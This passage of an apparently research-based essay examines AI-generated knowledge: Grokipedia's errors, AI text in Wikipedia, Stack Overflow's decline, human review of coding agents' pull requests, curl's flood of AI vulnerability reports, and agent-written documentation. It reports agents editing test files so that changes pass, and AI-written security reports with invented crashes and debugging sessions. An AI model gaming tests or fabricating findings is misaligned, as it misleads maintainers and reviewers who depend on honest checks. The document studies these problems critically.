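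Instead, there are complaints from people who looked themselves up on Grokipedia. DiResta, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, reports that her original entry accused her team at Stanford of censoring 22 million tweets during the 2020 election, which it had not done. Savage (2026), in *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News*, describes a blog post listing errors in his entry. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, also found errors, but credits the site with finding details from obscure parts of the internet. People know their own lives well, so they are well placed to check these entries. But people with bad entries are the most likely to write about them, and nobody ran the same check on their Wikipedia articles. The complaints show that serious errors got through, but they can't be used to estimate the error rate.

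xAI has said little in reply. When the news agency AFP asked about Triedman and Mantzarlis' findings, according to eNCA's *Musk's Grokipedia leans on 'questionable' sources, study says*, it received the automatic message "Legacy Media Lies." Musk himself had conceded a day earlier that the site had a "long way to go" before it was good enough.

### AI text inside Wikipedia

People also paste model-written text into Wikipedia, although its rules now forbid most of it. For *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff ran two detectors on 2,909 English articles created in August 2024. They set each detector to flag at most about 1% of articles from before March 2022. One flagged 5.4% of the new articles and the other 3.3%, with 45 articles flagged by both.

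Brooks and colleagues read the histories of those 45. Eight advertised something, such as a business or website, and eight pushed a political view. One user had changed the result of an Albanian conflict from "Mixed Results" to "Victory" and, an hour later, created a new article on the fighting that both detectors flagged. In three cases the author had openly translated an article from another language. Others came from enthusiasts who produced dozens of tidy articles on snakes, fungi or American football players. Most of the 45 already had a warning label from a moderator or bot, and moderators had deleted several. One article, about an English country house that was for sale, had a source link labelled "fictional".

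The faults in these cases were easy to catch because they were visible on the page, but a newer measurement suggests that the typical fault is harder to see. Wiki Education, a non-profit that helps university students write Wikipedia articles as coursework, reported in January 2026 that the Pangram detector had flagged 178 of the 3,078 articles its students had created since 2022. Only about 7% of the flagged articles cited sources that didn't exist, but in more than two-thirds, staff found sentences that cited a real, relevant-looking source that didn't contain the information. A patroller can spot a missing citation in seconds, but has to get hold of the source and read it to find out that it doesn't support the sentence.

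Students on a supervised course aren't typical Wikipedia editors, so neither the 178 nor the two-thirds figure represents the whole site. People misread their sources too, and there is no comparable figure for the articles that students wrote themselves.

### Neglected subjects, small languages and old mistakes

Volunteers write about what interests them, which leaves gaps that a machine could fill. Grokipedia did not fill them at launch. Hadad and colleagues estimate that, with other factors held equal, it included 83% of Wikipedia's most-viewed group of pages and 0.5% of the least-viewed group. It has since grown to about six million articles, which may well include subjects that Wikipedia lacks. DiResta and Robertson, who are otherwise critical, found many of its articles well structured and thorough.

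Small languages have the greatest need for machine translation but also face the greatest danger from it, because few people are available to check the result. In September 2025, *MIT Technology Review* reported estimates from volunteers on four African-language Wikipedias that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. Kenneth Wehr, who looked after the Greenlandic edition, had found that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of it, increasingly with translation software, and he asked Wikimedia to close it. Flawed articles can help readers who are able to judge them, but they are worse than no articles for people learning the language from them and for translation models that have little other Greenlandic text to learn from.

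Speed is an advantage while the system is running. In the early months, Grok took a median of about three minutes to decide on a suggestion, whereas a dispute on a Wikipedia talk page can last for weeks. A quick automated decision is probably good enough for a new release date or election result, where a reliable source is easy to find.

The strongest case is for models that look for errors and leave the decision to a person, because a false alarm then takes a little of the editor's time but leaves the article unchanged. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that searches Wikipedia for statements that contradict each other, such as two dates for the same battle. By the paper's estimate, at least 3.3% of facts in the English edition conflict with another fact there. Experienced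 editors who used the tool found 64.7% more contradictions in the same time.

### Stack Overflow loses its questions

Programmers now post far fewer questions on Stack Overflow, where they vote on each other's answers. Its public database shows roughly 200,000 new questions a month at the peak in 2014, about 110,000 in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, about 25,000 in December 2024, and fewer than 5,000 in December 2025.

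The number had nearly halved before ChatGPT existed. By then the site already had answers to most common questions, and moderators closed new ones as duplicates, often brusquely. Some programmers had moved to chat groups or to the discussion pages of individual projects. These causes persisted after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate its effect.

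*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where the early ChatGPT was little help. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites. The estimate assumes that all of them would otherwise have followed similar trends. If some Russian and Chinese programmers used ChatGPT anyway, the true effect was larger.

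A slump in hiring might also have reduced the number of questions, since technology companies were laying off staff at the time. But Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The Consequences of Generative AI for Online Knowledge Communities*, found no similar decline in programming groups on Reddit, which a slump should have affected too. They suggest that people go to Reddit partly to socialize. Neither study extends to 2025, so they can't show how much of the later collapse was due to chatbots, though chatbots have become much better at programming since the studies' data were collected.

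Moving from Stack Overflow to a chatbot is often an improvement for the person asking. A chatbot replies in seconds and never closes a question as a duplicate. Stack Overflow's users could be strict even with people who tried to improve posts. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) lists 17 reasons reviewers reject proposed corrections, and one reviewer agreed that changing "is 3 hours" to "are 3 hours" was correct but rejected the edit as too small.

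That pedantry drove people away, but it also meant that somebody had read the post. When an answer on the site stops working in a new version of a program, a reader can say so underneath, vote it down or post a better one, and later visitors benefit. If the same answer comes from a chatbot, the user who finds the fault may get a corrected reply, but the next person to ask won't see the correction. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced users cut back on posting as much as new ones, and that the average quality of posts, judged by votes, did not change, which suggests the lost questions weren't only beginners' duplicates.

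### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Wikipedia's decline is much milder. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views over the previous few months were about 8% lower than a year earlier. It attributed the drop to search engines and chatbots that answer questions directly, often with Wikipedia's material, and to young people moving to social video. The foundation calculated the figure after revising how it separates people from bots, because it had noticed that many apparently human visits that spring were automated. The figure only compares one year with the next, without a comparison group like the Russian and Chinese sites to indicate what would have happened without AI.

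Grokipedia itself doesn't seem to have taken readers away from Wikipedia. Leung and Strumpf studied 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies and found that pages with a Grokipedia counterpart later received more views and human edits than other pages, according to a summary by Mehdizadeh and colleagues. The increase in editing was larger where the two versions differed more. Perhaps people who disliked Grokipedia's version improved Wikipedia's. But Grokipedia had selected popular pages, which may have been gaining attention for other reasons.

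Fewer readers could eventually mean fewer editors, because many people make their first edit after noticing a mistake, and a chatbot's answer has no edit button. The number of editors shows no clear sign of this so far. The number of people making at least five edits a month on the English Wikipedia peaked in 2007 and had fallen by more than a third by 2013, long before chatbots, and has since recovered a little. Researchers usually blame the earlier loss on stricter rules and on automated tools that undid newcomers' first edits. Wikipedia had introduced both to cope with more contributions than its volunteers could check by hand.

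## Code written by agents and who reviews it

Unlike Wikipedia, most software projects check a change before they publish it, so a reviewer can catch a coding agent's mistake before anyone runs the code.

Suppose a user reports that a program crashes whenever a file name contains an accent. A developer passes the report to a coding agent, which searches the code, edits a few files, runs the project's tests and revises its edits until they pass. The agent saves its work as commits, the steps in a project's history, and opens a pull request to have them merged. The project's servers then run the tests again on a clean copy of the code, which is called continuous integration. An AI reviewer may leave comments, and a maintainer can ask for changes, close the request or merge it. In many projects, the developer who started the agent can also merge its work.

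After the next release, other projects download the new code in packages, which are bundles of code that their programs build on. Developers who update a package rarely read the lines that changed, so the original project's review is often the last time anyone reads the code before it runs on other people's machines.

### What a passing test shows

An automated test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the test's author expected. For example, if a shop's software should subtract a discount before adding tax, a test can enter one order and check the total. A pass shows that the code gets that order right, but is only weak evidence that it handles untested orders correctly. It is no evidence that the shop wanted the discount or that the next developer will understand the code.

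Tests are even weaker when the agent also writes them. An agent that misreads the request and takes the discount off after tax may also write a test that checks for the wrong total, and that test will pass. According to Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), which tracks agents on public GitHub, 69.2% of merged pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and 47.5% of those from Anthropic's Claude Code changed a test file. These percentages don't separate useful new tests from ones the agent weakened or deleted.

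Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people with code review experience. They point out that a pull request can have a polished description and generated tests and still leave a reviewer unsure how the change handles unusual cases, how it fits the project, and who will maintain it.

Even thorough testing misses flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, run many tests on its code and feed it random input around the clock, according to lead developer Stenberg (2026) in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. Yet in *Daniel's week* of 9 October 2026, he wrote that 24 vulnerabilities were waiting for fixes in a single release, a record for the project.

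### How much public code agents write

Agents often leave a mark in a project's history, such as a pull request from the agent's own account or a line at the end of a commit message that names the agent as co-author. Researchers count these marks because they can't reliably tell from the code itself who wrote it.

Nesbitt, a developer who tracks open-source packages, searched for such marks in the 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the packages that other software depends on most. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) covers about a million repositories that a security foundation considers critical. Amplifying's figures cover all of public GitHub, including hobby projects and abandoned experiments.

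| Source | What it counted | Share with an agent's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Nesbitt | Commits in 5,682 critical repositories | 0.48% in August 2025, 5.32% in July 2026 |
| AI World | Pull requests in about 1 million critical repositories | 2% in October 2025, 10% in May 2026 |
| Amplifying | The 1,805 newest public pull requests at two moments | 21%, late October 2026 |
| Amplifying | Public pull requests in 32 programming languages | 30.1%, October 2026 |

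The share of commits that carry a mark depends heavily on which projects are searched. For the first half of 2026, Nesbitt searched for the same two kinds of mark in his own set and in fifteen large projects that another analyst picked. He found them on 3.57% of commits in his set and 0.54% in the fifteen. Within his set, four in five active repositories had no marked commit all year, and ten repositories supplied 40.8% of the marked commits. The difference between Amplifying's two figures is too large to be chance, so it probably comes from the time windows or the choice of languages.

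Commits that people made with declared AI help rose from 0.08% to 4.92%, accounting for nearly all the growth in Nesbitt's data. Commits under an agent's own identity began and ended the year at about 0.4%. Most of the marked code therefore passed through a developer's account, though the mark doesn't show whether the developer read it.

All these shares are minimums, because much agent work is unmarked. When Codex runs on a developer's own computer, its commits appear under the developer's name. Google's Gemini CLI doesn't sign its work by default, and some projects combine several commits into one when merging, which can remove the co-author line. The shares are minimums for how many changes agents helped with, not for how much they wrote, because Nesbitt counts a commit once whether it altered one line or ten thousand.

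A share can also rise because tools start labeling their commits. Cursor, a popular code editor with built-in agents, labeled almost none before February 2026 and then about a million a month. That probably doesn't explain the rise in Nesbitt's data. The jump there in February and March came almost entirely from Claude Code, whose co-author lines went from 97 in December to 2,037 in March. Amplifying's weekly totals need more caution, because the text of its November edition still puts Codex at a steady 135,000 to 155,000 pull requests a week, while the table above it lists 318,000.

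AI companies report much higher shares for their own code. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In October 2024, Google's chief executive said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, and that engineers reviewed and accepted it. Both companies sell coding tools, and outsiders cannot inspect the code to check these figures. The figures also seem to measure the amount of code rather than the number of marked commits, which may explain part of the gap.

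### Did a person look at it?

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests from GitHub repositories that at least 100 users had bookmarked. About 61% had no recorded review and another 23% had comments only from AI agents, so 84% had no recorded human involvement.

The kind of project explains much of this. In repositories that also had human-written pull requests in the dataset, 69.9% of agents' pull requests and 69.2% of people's had no human reviewer. In the remaining repositories, about 90% of agents' pull requests had none. However, about a quarter of people's comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of their comments on human pull requests.

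A missing review record is weak evidence that nobody reviewed the code. Duma and colleagues count every pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if a maintainer approved it. The developer may also have read the change before opening the pull request, or discussed it with colleagues in a chat. Records can also overstate review, because an "lgtm" ("looks good to me") comment counts as human review even if its author didn't read the code.

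The second large study, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), followed 2,860 repositories up to February 2026 and found that human review of agent pull requests quickly became more common. Among repositories with agent pull requests, the share that merged all of them without human review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. The share of individual agent pull requests that went unreviewed fell from over half to about 12%, slightly below the share for human changes, which stayed at about 14%.

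Both results can be right. The dataset that Duma and colleagues used ends in mid-2025, and Agarwal and colleagues also found that around half of the agent changes merged at that time had no human review. Duma's figure also includes pull requests that nobody merged, some of which may have been ignored.

The share of repositories also measures something different from the share of pull requests. If nine projects each review and merge one agent change, and a tenth merges 91 without reviewing any, then 91% of the changes are unreviewed, but only 10% of the projects merge everything unreviewed. A busy project also stops counting as one that merges everything unreviewed as soon as it reviews a single change, so the fall from 34% to 13% could overstate how much reviewing improved. The pull-request figures fell just as sharply, which suggests that the improvement was real.

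Agarwal and colleagues count the developer who started the agent as a human reviewer. In an average project, this developer was the only person in the discussion on 40.1% of merged agent changes, and a second person took part in about 25%. For human changes, the author was the only participant in 21.5% of cases, and someone else took part in 48%. Agent changes therefore get more independent review than human ones if the agent is considered the author and the developer a second reader, but less if the agent is considered a tool and the developer is checking their own work.

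I'd count a developer who reads code an agent wrote at their request as a partial check. The developer can notice a bug in the code but, having written the request, may share the misunderstanding behind it. Amplifying applied a stricter test to 268 merged agent changes from August 2026, excluding small personal projects, and found that 44% had a human reviewer other than the author. The sample is small, and the rate varied widely between agents.

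Projects also seem to choose which agent changes to read. Among projects that merged some changes unreviewed, Agarwal and colleagues found no human review on 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their reorganisations of existing code and 25% of their bug fixes. For human changes, the rates ranged only from 8% to 14%. A bad test can let faulty code through for years, though tests may look harmless because they don't run in the finished program. The overall trend is in dispute, since another study that Agarwal and colleagues cite found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

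### When only an AI reviewer comments

Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, compared pull requests by who had commented on them. People merged 68% of the 1,176 with comments only from people and 45% of the 281 with comments only from automated reviewers. The comparison leaves out pull requests that somebody had formally approved or sent back for changes.

Maintainers may comment on the changes they want and leave the rest to a program. Their interest would then explain both the human comments and the merges, so the gap doesn't show that AI review makes a change less likely to succeed. Changes reviewed by programs were twice as likely to still be open (20% against 10%), which fits this explanation. Some of the "review agents" were security scanners, which look only for certain kinds of fault.

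Chowdhury and Ferdous also blame noise, because in 60% of the closed pull requests with only automated comments, fewer than a third of the comments raised an important problem. But they measured noise only in the 98 pull requests that people closed. The comments on the 127 that people merged may have been just as noisy.

### After the merge

The decision to merge code doesn't measure its quality, so it helps to look at what happened to the code afterwards. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) searched for follow-up fixes in popular repositories during the first half of 2025. They collected later bug fixes that changed at least one of the same files within 30 days, and used a language model to judge whether each one corrected the earlier change. When a person checked a sample, 90% of the fixes the model had identified were genuine.

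By this measure, 3.68% of 2,012 agent changes needed a fix within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of 4,063 human changes. That is about 13 extra fixes per thousand merges. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39), so the true odds could be only slightly higher or more than double.

A fix appears in these figures only if somebody noticed the fault, so projects that watch agent code more closely would find more faults in it. Faults that stayed hidden for more than a month are missing from the figures for both groups. The agent that wrote the change made 69.6% of the fixes to agent changes, though a person may have had to spot the problem and ask for the fix. The agents date from early 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them.

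Within a repository, agent changes with ten times as many review items had 2.4 times the odds of a later fix. Difficult changes probably attract both more review and more fixes, so the number of comments on a pull request is a poor guide to how safe it is.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also summarise earlier work on how long agent code lasts. Rahman and Shihab (not the Rahman of the reviewer survey) found that developers later modify agent code less often than human code, but that a larger share of the modifications are corrections. Unmodified code may be sound, or it may be in a part of the project that few people use. Liu and colleagues ran automatic code checkers and found that 22.7% of the problems agents had introduced were still there in the latest version. Without the same figure for human code, it is unclear whether agents leave more problems behind than people do.

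The evidence on security is older and less direct. In an experiment at Stanford in 2022, Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Sandoval and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 58 students and found that those with an assistant produced at most 10% more critical security bugs. Both experiments tested assistants that suggested code to a human programmer, so the results may not apply to an agent that plans, writes and tests a whole change.

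On several measures, agents do about as well as people or better. More than 95% of their merged changes had no identified fix within a month. In repositories with both human and agent authors, a person or a bot reviewed agent changes slightly more often than human ones (71% against 65%). Rejection isn't always a sign of bad code. In a study of rejected agent pull requests that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite, only 35.7% were clear failures by the agent.

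### What curl's maintainers had to read

In open-source projects, the reviewers are often volunteers. The best-documented case is curl. Although it concerns reports of security flaws rather than pull requests, the imbalance between writing and reviewing is similar, because a program can write a report in minutes that a person may need days to assess. According to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), a team of seven received three or four reports a week in September 2025, and assessing each one took from a few hours to several days.

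Many of the AI-written reports were worthless at first. Stenberg describes one in which the faulty function, the crash and the debugging session offered as proof were all invented. According to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions*, curl received seven reports within sixteen hours in January 2026, and none identified a vulnerability. Geerling (2026), in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, writes that the share of useful reports had dropped from 15% to 5%. On 1 February, curl stopped paying rewards for valid reports, to remove the incentive to submit bad ones.

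By spring, the false reports had almost disappeared. Stenberg thinks better tools were the main reason, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. In April, 15% to 16% of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities and another 30% described ordinary bugs, as Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop* reported. Maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox, Git and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same change.

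The better reports increased the workload. A maintainer can quickly dismiss an obvious invention, but has to reproduce a plausible fault, work out whether an attacker could use it, and often write the fix. Several people may also run the same tool and report the same flaw. In May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg, whom Willison (2026) quotes in *The pressure*. The team refused all reports in July to rest and postponed a release by two weeks, as Stenberg (2026) had announced in *curl summer of bliss*. During one stretch in October, about ten reports arrived each day.

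Some people have advised Stenberg to ignore anything that AI helped to write. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he answers that the reports are typically accurate, and that ignoring real vulnerabilities because AI found them would leave users exposed. He is right, and curl's users benefit from the fixes. But the people who run the tools don't do most of the work of checking the tools' findings.

After a scan in November, curl received 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email from a free service it had signed up for, in which Anthropic searches important open-source projects for security flaws. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs at all, and the patch suggested in the remaining report would have created the vulnerability that the report warned about. Although 41 of the 45 reports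 identified real problems, the maintainers had to examine all of them to learn which five mattered for security. Curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered the number confirmed. Two weeks after the email, eleven of the bugs still hadn't been fixed.

AI-assisted pull requests to curl also rose steeply that autumn. In *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026, Stenberg complains of contributors who paste long generated explanations, and suspects that some don't understand the change their agent made. Curl now allows each contributor only two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the project also moved all but the most serious security reports into the open on 26 October so that anyone can help assess them.

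Such limits can also keep out people who would have become useful contributors. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 repositories in which the merge rate for one-time contributors fell about 18% below the level expected without AI-generated contributions. Most reviewers in Rahman and colleagues' own survey did not want to reject AI-written changes outright. They were willing to read a change if it was small, the contributor could explain it and had tested it properly, and someone would stay to maintain it after the merge.

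## Documentation that agents write and agents read

Tests and reviewers catch some of the mistakes in agents' code, but they catch fewer in the documentation. Some companies use agents to generate wikis about other people's software, such as DeepWiki, from the AI company Cognition, and Google's Code Wiki. Developers have agents update a project's own manual in pull requests, often alongside the code. Agents also write for later agents, in working notes and in context files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which contain a project's layout, instructions for running it and rules for coding agents to follow. Maintainers can reject a bad change to their own manual or context file, but anyone can publish a wiki about their project without their approval.

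### How a repository becomes a wiki

A wiki generator usually starts by indexing the code. It splits the files into pieces and stores them so that a model can look them up by exact words, such as a function's name, or by meaning. *Context-as-AI-Service* (Gawde, Repantis and colleagues, 2026) describes an index of this kind at Meta that also covers tests, examples and existing manuals.

A large project has more code than a model can take in at once, so a documentation generator summarises it in parts. *CodeWiki* (Hoang, Le-Anh and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source generator, separate from Google's product, that divides a project among several agents and then combines their descriptions and diagrams into documentation for the whole project.

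The generator also links its statements to the source files so readers can check them. A link to a real function doesn't prove the sentence about it is right, just as a real citation on Wikipedia may not support the claim next to it. When the code changes, the generator has to redo the affected pages, or the wiki will describe an older version. Google's Code Wiki regenerates pages automatically. Regenerating a page removes outdated statements, but it can also add a mistake to a page that was correct.

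There is little independent evidence on how good these wikis are. Hoang and colleagues report that their own tool scored 68.79% for quality, 4.73 points higher than DeepWiki, but language models did the grading and the score isn't the share of statements that are true. The other evidence is mostly anecdotal. Some developers value DeepWiki for helping them understand unfamiliar code quickly, especially when a project has little documentation of its own. Some maintainers complain that it describes their software wrongly and that readers mistake it for official documentation. These reports, like the complaints about Grokipedia, can't show how common errors are.

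A wiki can also mislead even when it describes the code accurately. Arman and Molybog (2026), in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, wrote a small program that allows or denies access. The program applied its rules in the order they arrived, although the intended design was to apply them by priority. OpenWiki, a generator from the company LangChain, correctly reported that the program ignored priority. Arman and Molybog then asked an agent to add a function that followed the intended design. The agent failed all four attempts with OpenWiki's page and all four with no documentation. It succeeded every time with a description that stated the intended design.

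The comparison is lopsided because the people who wrote that description already knew the answer. But any generator that works only from code has the same problem, so if the code contains a bug, the wiki may present it as intended behavior.

### No test fails when a sentence is false

If an agent breaks a function, a failing test may block the merge, but the tests won't catch a false sentence in the manual because they only run the code. Some projects check links and run the code samples in their documentation, but this leaves most sentences untested.

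Suppose a backup program has a setting called "keep", and according to its guide, a value of 30 stores backups for 30 days. A developer asks an agent to make the program's disk use more predictable. The agent changes the setting to count backups instead of days and updates the tests to match, but doesn't update the guide. The tests pass, and the developer merges the change.

A month later, a user asks another agent to back up a database every hour and store the backups for 30 days. The agent reads the guide and sets "keep" to 30. The program accepts the value, which is valid under either meaning, and deletes every backup more than about 30 hours old. The user finds out when they need a file from the previous week.

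A reviewer could have prevented this only by remembering that the guide mentioned the setting, because the guide was not among the changed files. The second agent could have found the discrepancy by reading the program's code, but an agent that installs and configures software often has only the manual.

Gawde and colleagues found similar faults at Meta. A series of AI steps had written a tutorial for one of the company's software development kits. The tutorial passed all five stages, and the automatic checker confirmed 17 claims about functions and values. When an agent with access to the team's index reviewed the tutorial again, it found a wrong file address that would make the example fail. The tutorial also omitted a component that the example needed to compile.

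In a second test, an agent with ordinary search tools reviewed the comments in a 900-line file. It filled in five missing comments but overlooked two false ones. One of these described a function as removing an object immediately, but code elsewhere delayed the removal until the next processing cycle. With the index, the agent found both errors. These results show why such errors are hard to find, since a comment can look right beside the code it describes but be wrong because of code in a file that the checker never opened. The team was evaluating its own tool on a single proprietary kit, so the results don't establish how common the errors are.

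### How often agents update the manual

*Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (De Michele and Tantithamthavorn, 2026) examined 29,669 agent pull requests that changed code, from 2,585 repositories. Of these, 63.2% changed no documentation file. The share was 55.2% for new features and 77.5% for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. Among the agents, it ranged from 48.1% for Claude Code to 72.8% for Devin, Cognition's coding agent.

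These percentages are not error rates. The agent in the backup example would count as having skipped the documentation, but so would one that tidied up internal code and had no reason to edit the manual. An agent that updated only the comments inside the code also counts as having skipped it, but an unrelated line in a list of recent changes counts as documentation.

The dataset lacks the file details needed to calculate a matching figure for human pull requests. Gao and Chen analysed an overlapping set from the same collection and found that 41.5% of agent pull requests changed documentation, including some that changed nothing else. They consider this high compared with how often people updated code comments in older studies, although comments aren't the same as manuals. When agents changed code and documentation in separate commits, they changed the code first 82.5% of the time.

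De Michele and Tantithamthavorn also looked for later bug fixes. Within 90 days, 16.6% of the files that agents had changed without updating documentation received a bug fix, compared with 14.9% of those changed along with documentation. The difference is small, and the comparison did not separate agent changes that fixed bugs from those that added features. Agents seldom update documentation when they fix a bug, and a file that has just had one bug may well have another, so missing documentation may not be the cause.

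Agents also tended not to add skipped documentation later. After 24.0% of the undocumented changes, an agent changed the same file again within 90 days in a pull request that also changed documentation. The figure was 48.2% for documented changes. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn interpret this as a growing debt. Part of the difference is probably harmless, because some files affect what users see and need documentation repeatedly, while others never need any.

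Half of the merged pull requests that included documentation were merged within 40 seconds of opening, even though they changed about 25 files on average. Nobody can review that much text in 40 seconds, though a developer may have read the changes before opening the pull request.

### Whether the updates are good enough

*DoGBench* tests how well agents write documentation. Each of its 292 tasks gives an agent a real project and either a code change or a reported gap in the documentation. The agent has to decide whether users need new documentation and, if so, write it. Users need it in 205 of the tasks. A language model grades the result against a list of specific requirements. In a check on 330 requirements, its verdicts matched the human ones 93.9% of the time.

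The best of seven agents scored 47.3 out of 100. The score is 2DN/(D + N), where D is the quality of the documentation and N is the percentage of tasks requiring no edits in which the agent made none. It is low if either number is low. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the best documentation, with a D of 44.1, but finished second with 46.2 because it made needless edits in 18 of the 35 scored tasks that required none. Even this agent produced an update without a critical defect in only 39% of the cases that needed an update.

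Agents invented features fairly rarely, but they more often described real features wrongly (36.6% of submissions) or left out something the reader needed to complete the task (45.5%). One agent wrote that version 4 of Helm, a tool for installing software on groups of servers, used a new method by default for both installations and upgrades. However, software installed with version 3 keeps the old method after an upgrade. The agent explained this further down, but a reader who stopped at the first sentence would have been wrong about the default.

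The results show that agents often fall short of what experienced technical writers would accept. Nobody gave human writers the same tasks, so the results don't establish whether agents do worse than the people who usually write such pages. Programmers in a hurry write many open-source manuals. Each agent also had only one attempt and no internet access, and two of the paper's authors work for a company that builds documentation agents.

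### What agents read

In the 557 programming sessions that Gao and Chen studied, 60.5% of agents' interactions with documentation involved files meant for agents. Instruction files accounted for 35.4%, and the agents' own plans and working notes for 25.1%. READMEs, which introduce a project, accounted for 6.5%, and reference pages for a program's functions accounted for 1.3%.

Agents usually opened documentation on their own initiative during ordinary work, and rarely in response to a problem. After a failed test, build or command, they turned to documentation first in only 5.4% of cases. Gao and Chen saw no case of an agent explicitly checking code against the documentation, though their logs would not show comparisons made in the model's reasoning. The logs also omitted manuals that agents read on websites and context files that loaded automatically. No person checked the program that sorted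 the documents into types, so the exact shares could be wrong.

Agents edit these instruction files too. They changed AGENTS.md in 692 of the pull requests, making it one of the documentation files they edited most often. An agent that misunderstands a project can therefore write its mistake into the context file and pass it on to every agent that works there afterwards.

### How accurate context files are

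In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders in context files from thousands of open-source projects. A program looked for each path in the project, and Ghimire reviewed a sample of the missing ones, because some were only examples or referred to files in the reader's own project. They repeated the procedure on READMEs to compare context files with documentation meant for people.

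| | Context files | READMEs |
|---|---|---|
| Paths mentioned | 41,090 | 1,857 |
| Paths the program could not find | 5.3% | 12.2% |
| Share of those that were real errors | 42% | 29% |
| Estimated error rate | 2.2% | 3.5% |

In projects where both kinds of file mentioned paths, the estimated rates were about 2.1% and 3.3%. Ghimire and Damian consider these similar, given the uncertainty in the samples.

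A path can be wrong from the start, or become wrong when someone moves or deletes the file it points to. Of the 2,182 missing paths in context files, 1,737 had never existed while the context file mentioned them, but only about 31% of those in the sample were real errors. The other 445 had once existed, and 30 of the 32 in the sample were real errors. At those rates, roughly 540 errors (56%) were there from the start and 420 (44%) developed later. Some of the early errors were folders that had been planned but never created, and a few looked invented.

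Outdated paths were uncommon partly because most of the files were new. About one in a hundred correct paths became outdated each month. Developers or their agents fixed 61% of these, usually in the same commit that moved the code. The rest had typically been wrong for two months when the study ended.

Ghimire and Damian checked only whether a path existed, so a line that described a folder of email templates as the payment code would have passed. Their study also covers context files regardless of who wrote them. Only a quarter of the files had a visible sign of an agent in their first commit. Missing paths were about as common in these files (4.9%) as in the others (5.5%), so the study gives no reason to think agents are worse than people at listing folders.

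Rules were less reliable than paths. The study tested 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, and confirmed that 33 (18%) were already false when they were written. One project's context file banned a code library from business code that already used it in 107 places. Many of the false rules seem to describe changes that the team was planning or had only partly made. A new colleague would probably ask about the contradiction, but an agent has only the rule and the conflicting code to go on.

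### Whether generated context files help

Several AI companies recommend that developers have an agent write the context file. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested this advice with four coding agents on 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from lesser-known ones. Each agent tried the tasks without a context file and with one it had generated itself. For the lesser-known projects, it also tried them with the developers' own file.

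The generated files lowered the average success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the well-known projects and 2 points on the others, and raised the cost by 20% and 23% respectively. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points. All three changes in success rate could be due to chance, but the difference of about four points between the developers' files and the generated files was statistically significant.

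The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a Python tool, an average of 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it, and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the higher cost. Most of the generated files contained an overview of the project, but these overviews did not help the agents find the relevant code sooner.

Generated files did help once Gloaguen and colleagues had deleted all the other documentation. Success then rose by 2.7% on average, and the generated files did better than those the developers had written. This suggests that generated files normally repeat what an agent can already find elsewhere. However, the agents had written the files before the deletion, so the files could have included information from the deleted pages. A project that never had documentation might gain less.

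Arman and Molybog got a similar result by hiding the code instead. When an agent had to rewrite a file without seeing it, a detailed generated description raised the average share of tests passed from 8% to 71%. When a different model could read the code, it solved 33 of 58 tasks without a description and 29 with a short one, a difference that could be chance. Documentation seems to help an agent mainly when it contains something the agent can't see for itself. Agents therefore depend on documentation most when they use closed-source products or online services, where they can't check it against the code.

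### Wrong documentation and missing documentation

An agent that finds no documentation may read the code or ask the user, but one that finds a false statement has less reason to do either. According to *Reversa* (de Macedo and da Costa, 2026), Macke and Doyle found in tests that incorrect documentation can harm a language model's understanding of code, while missing or incomplete documentation does not necessarily do so.

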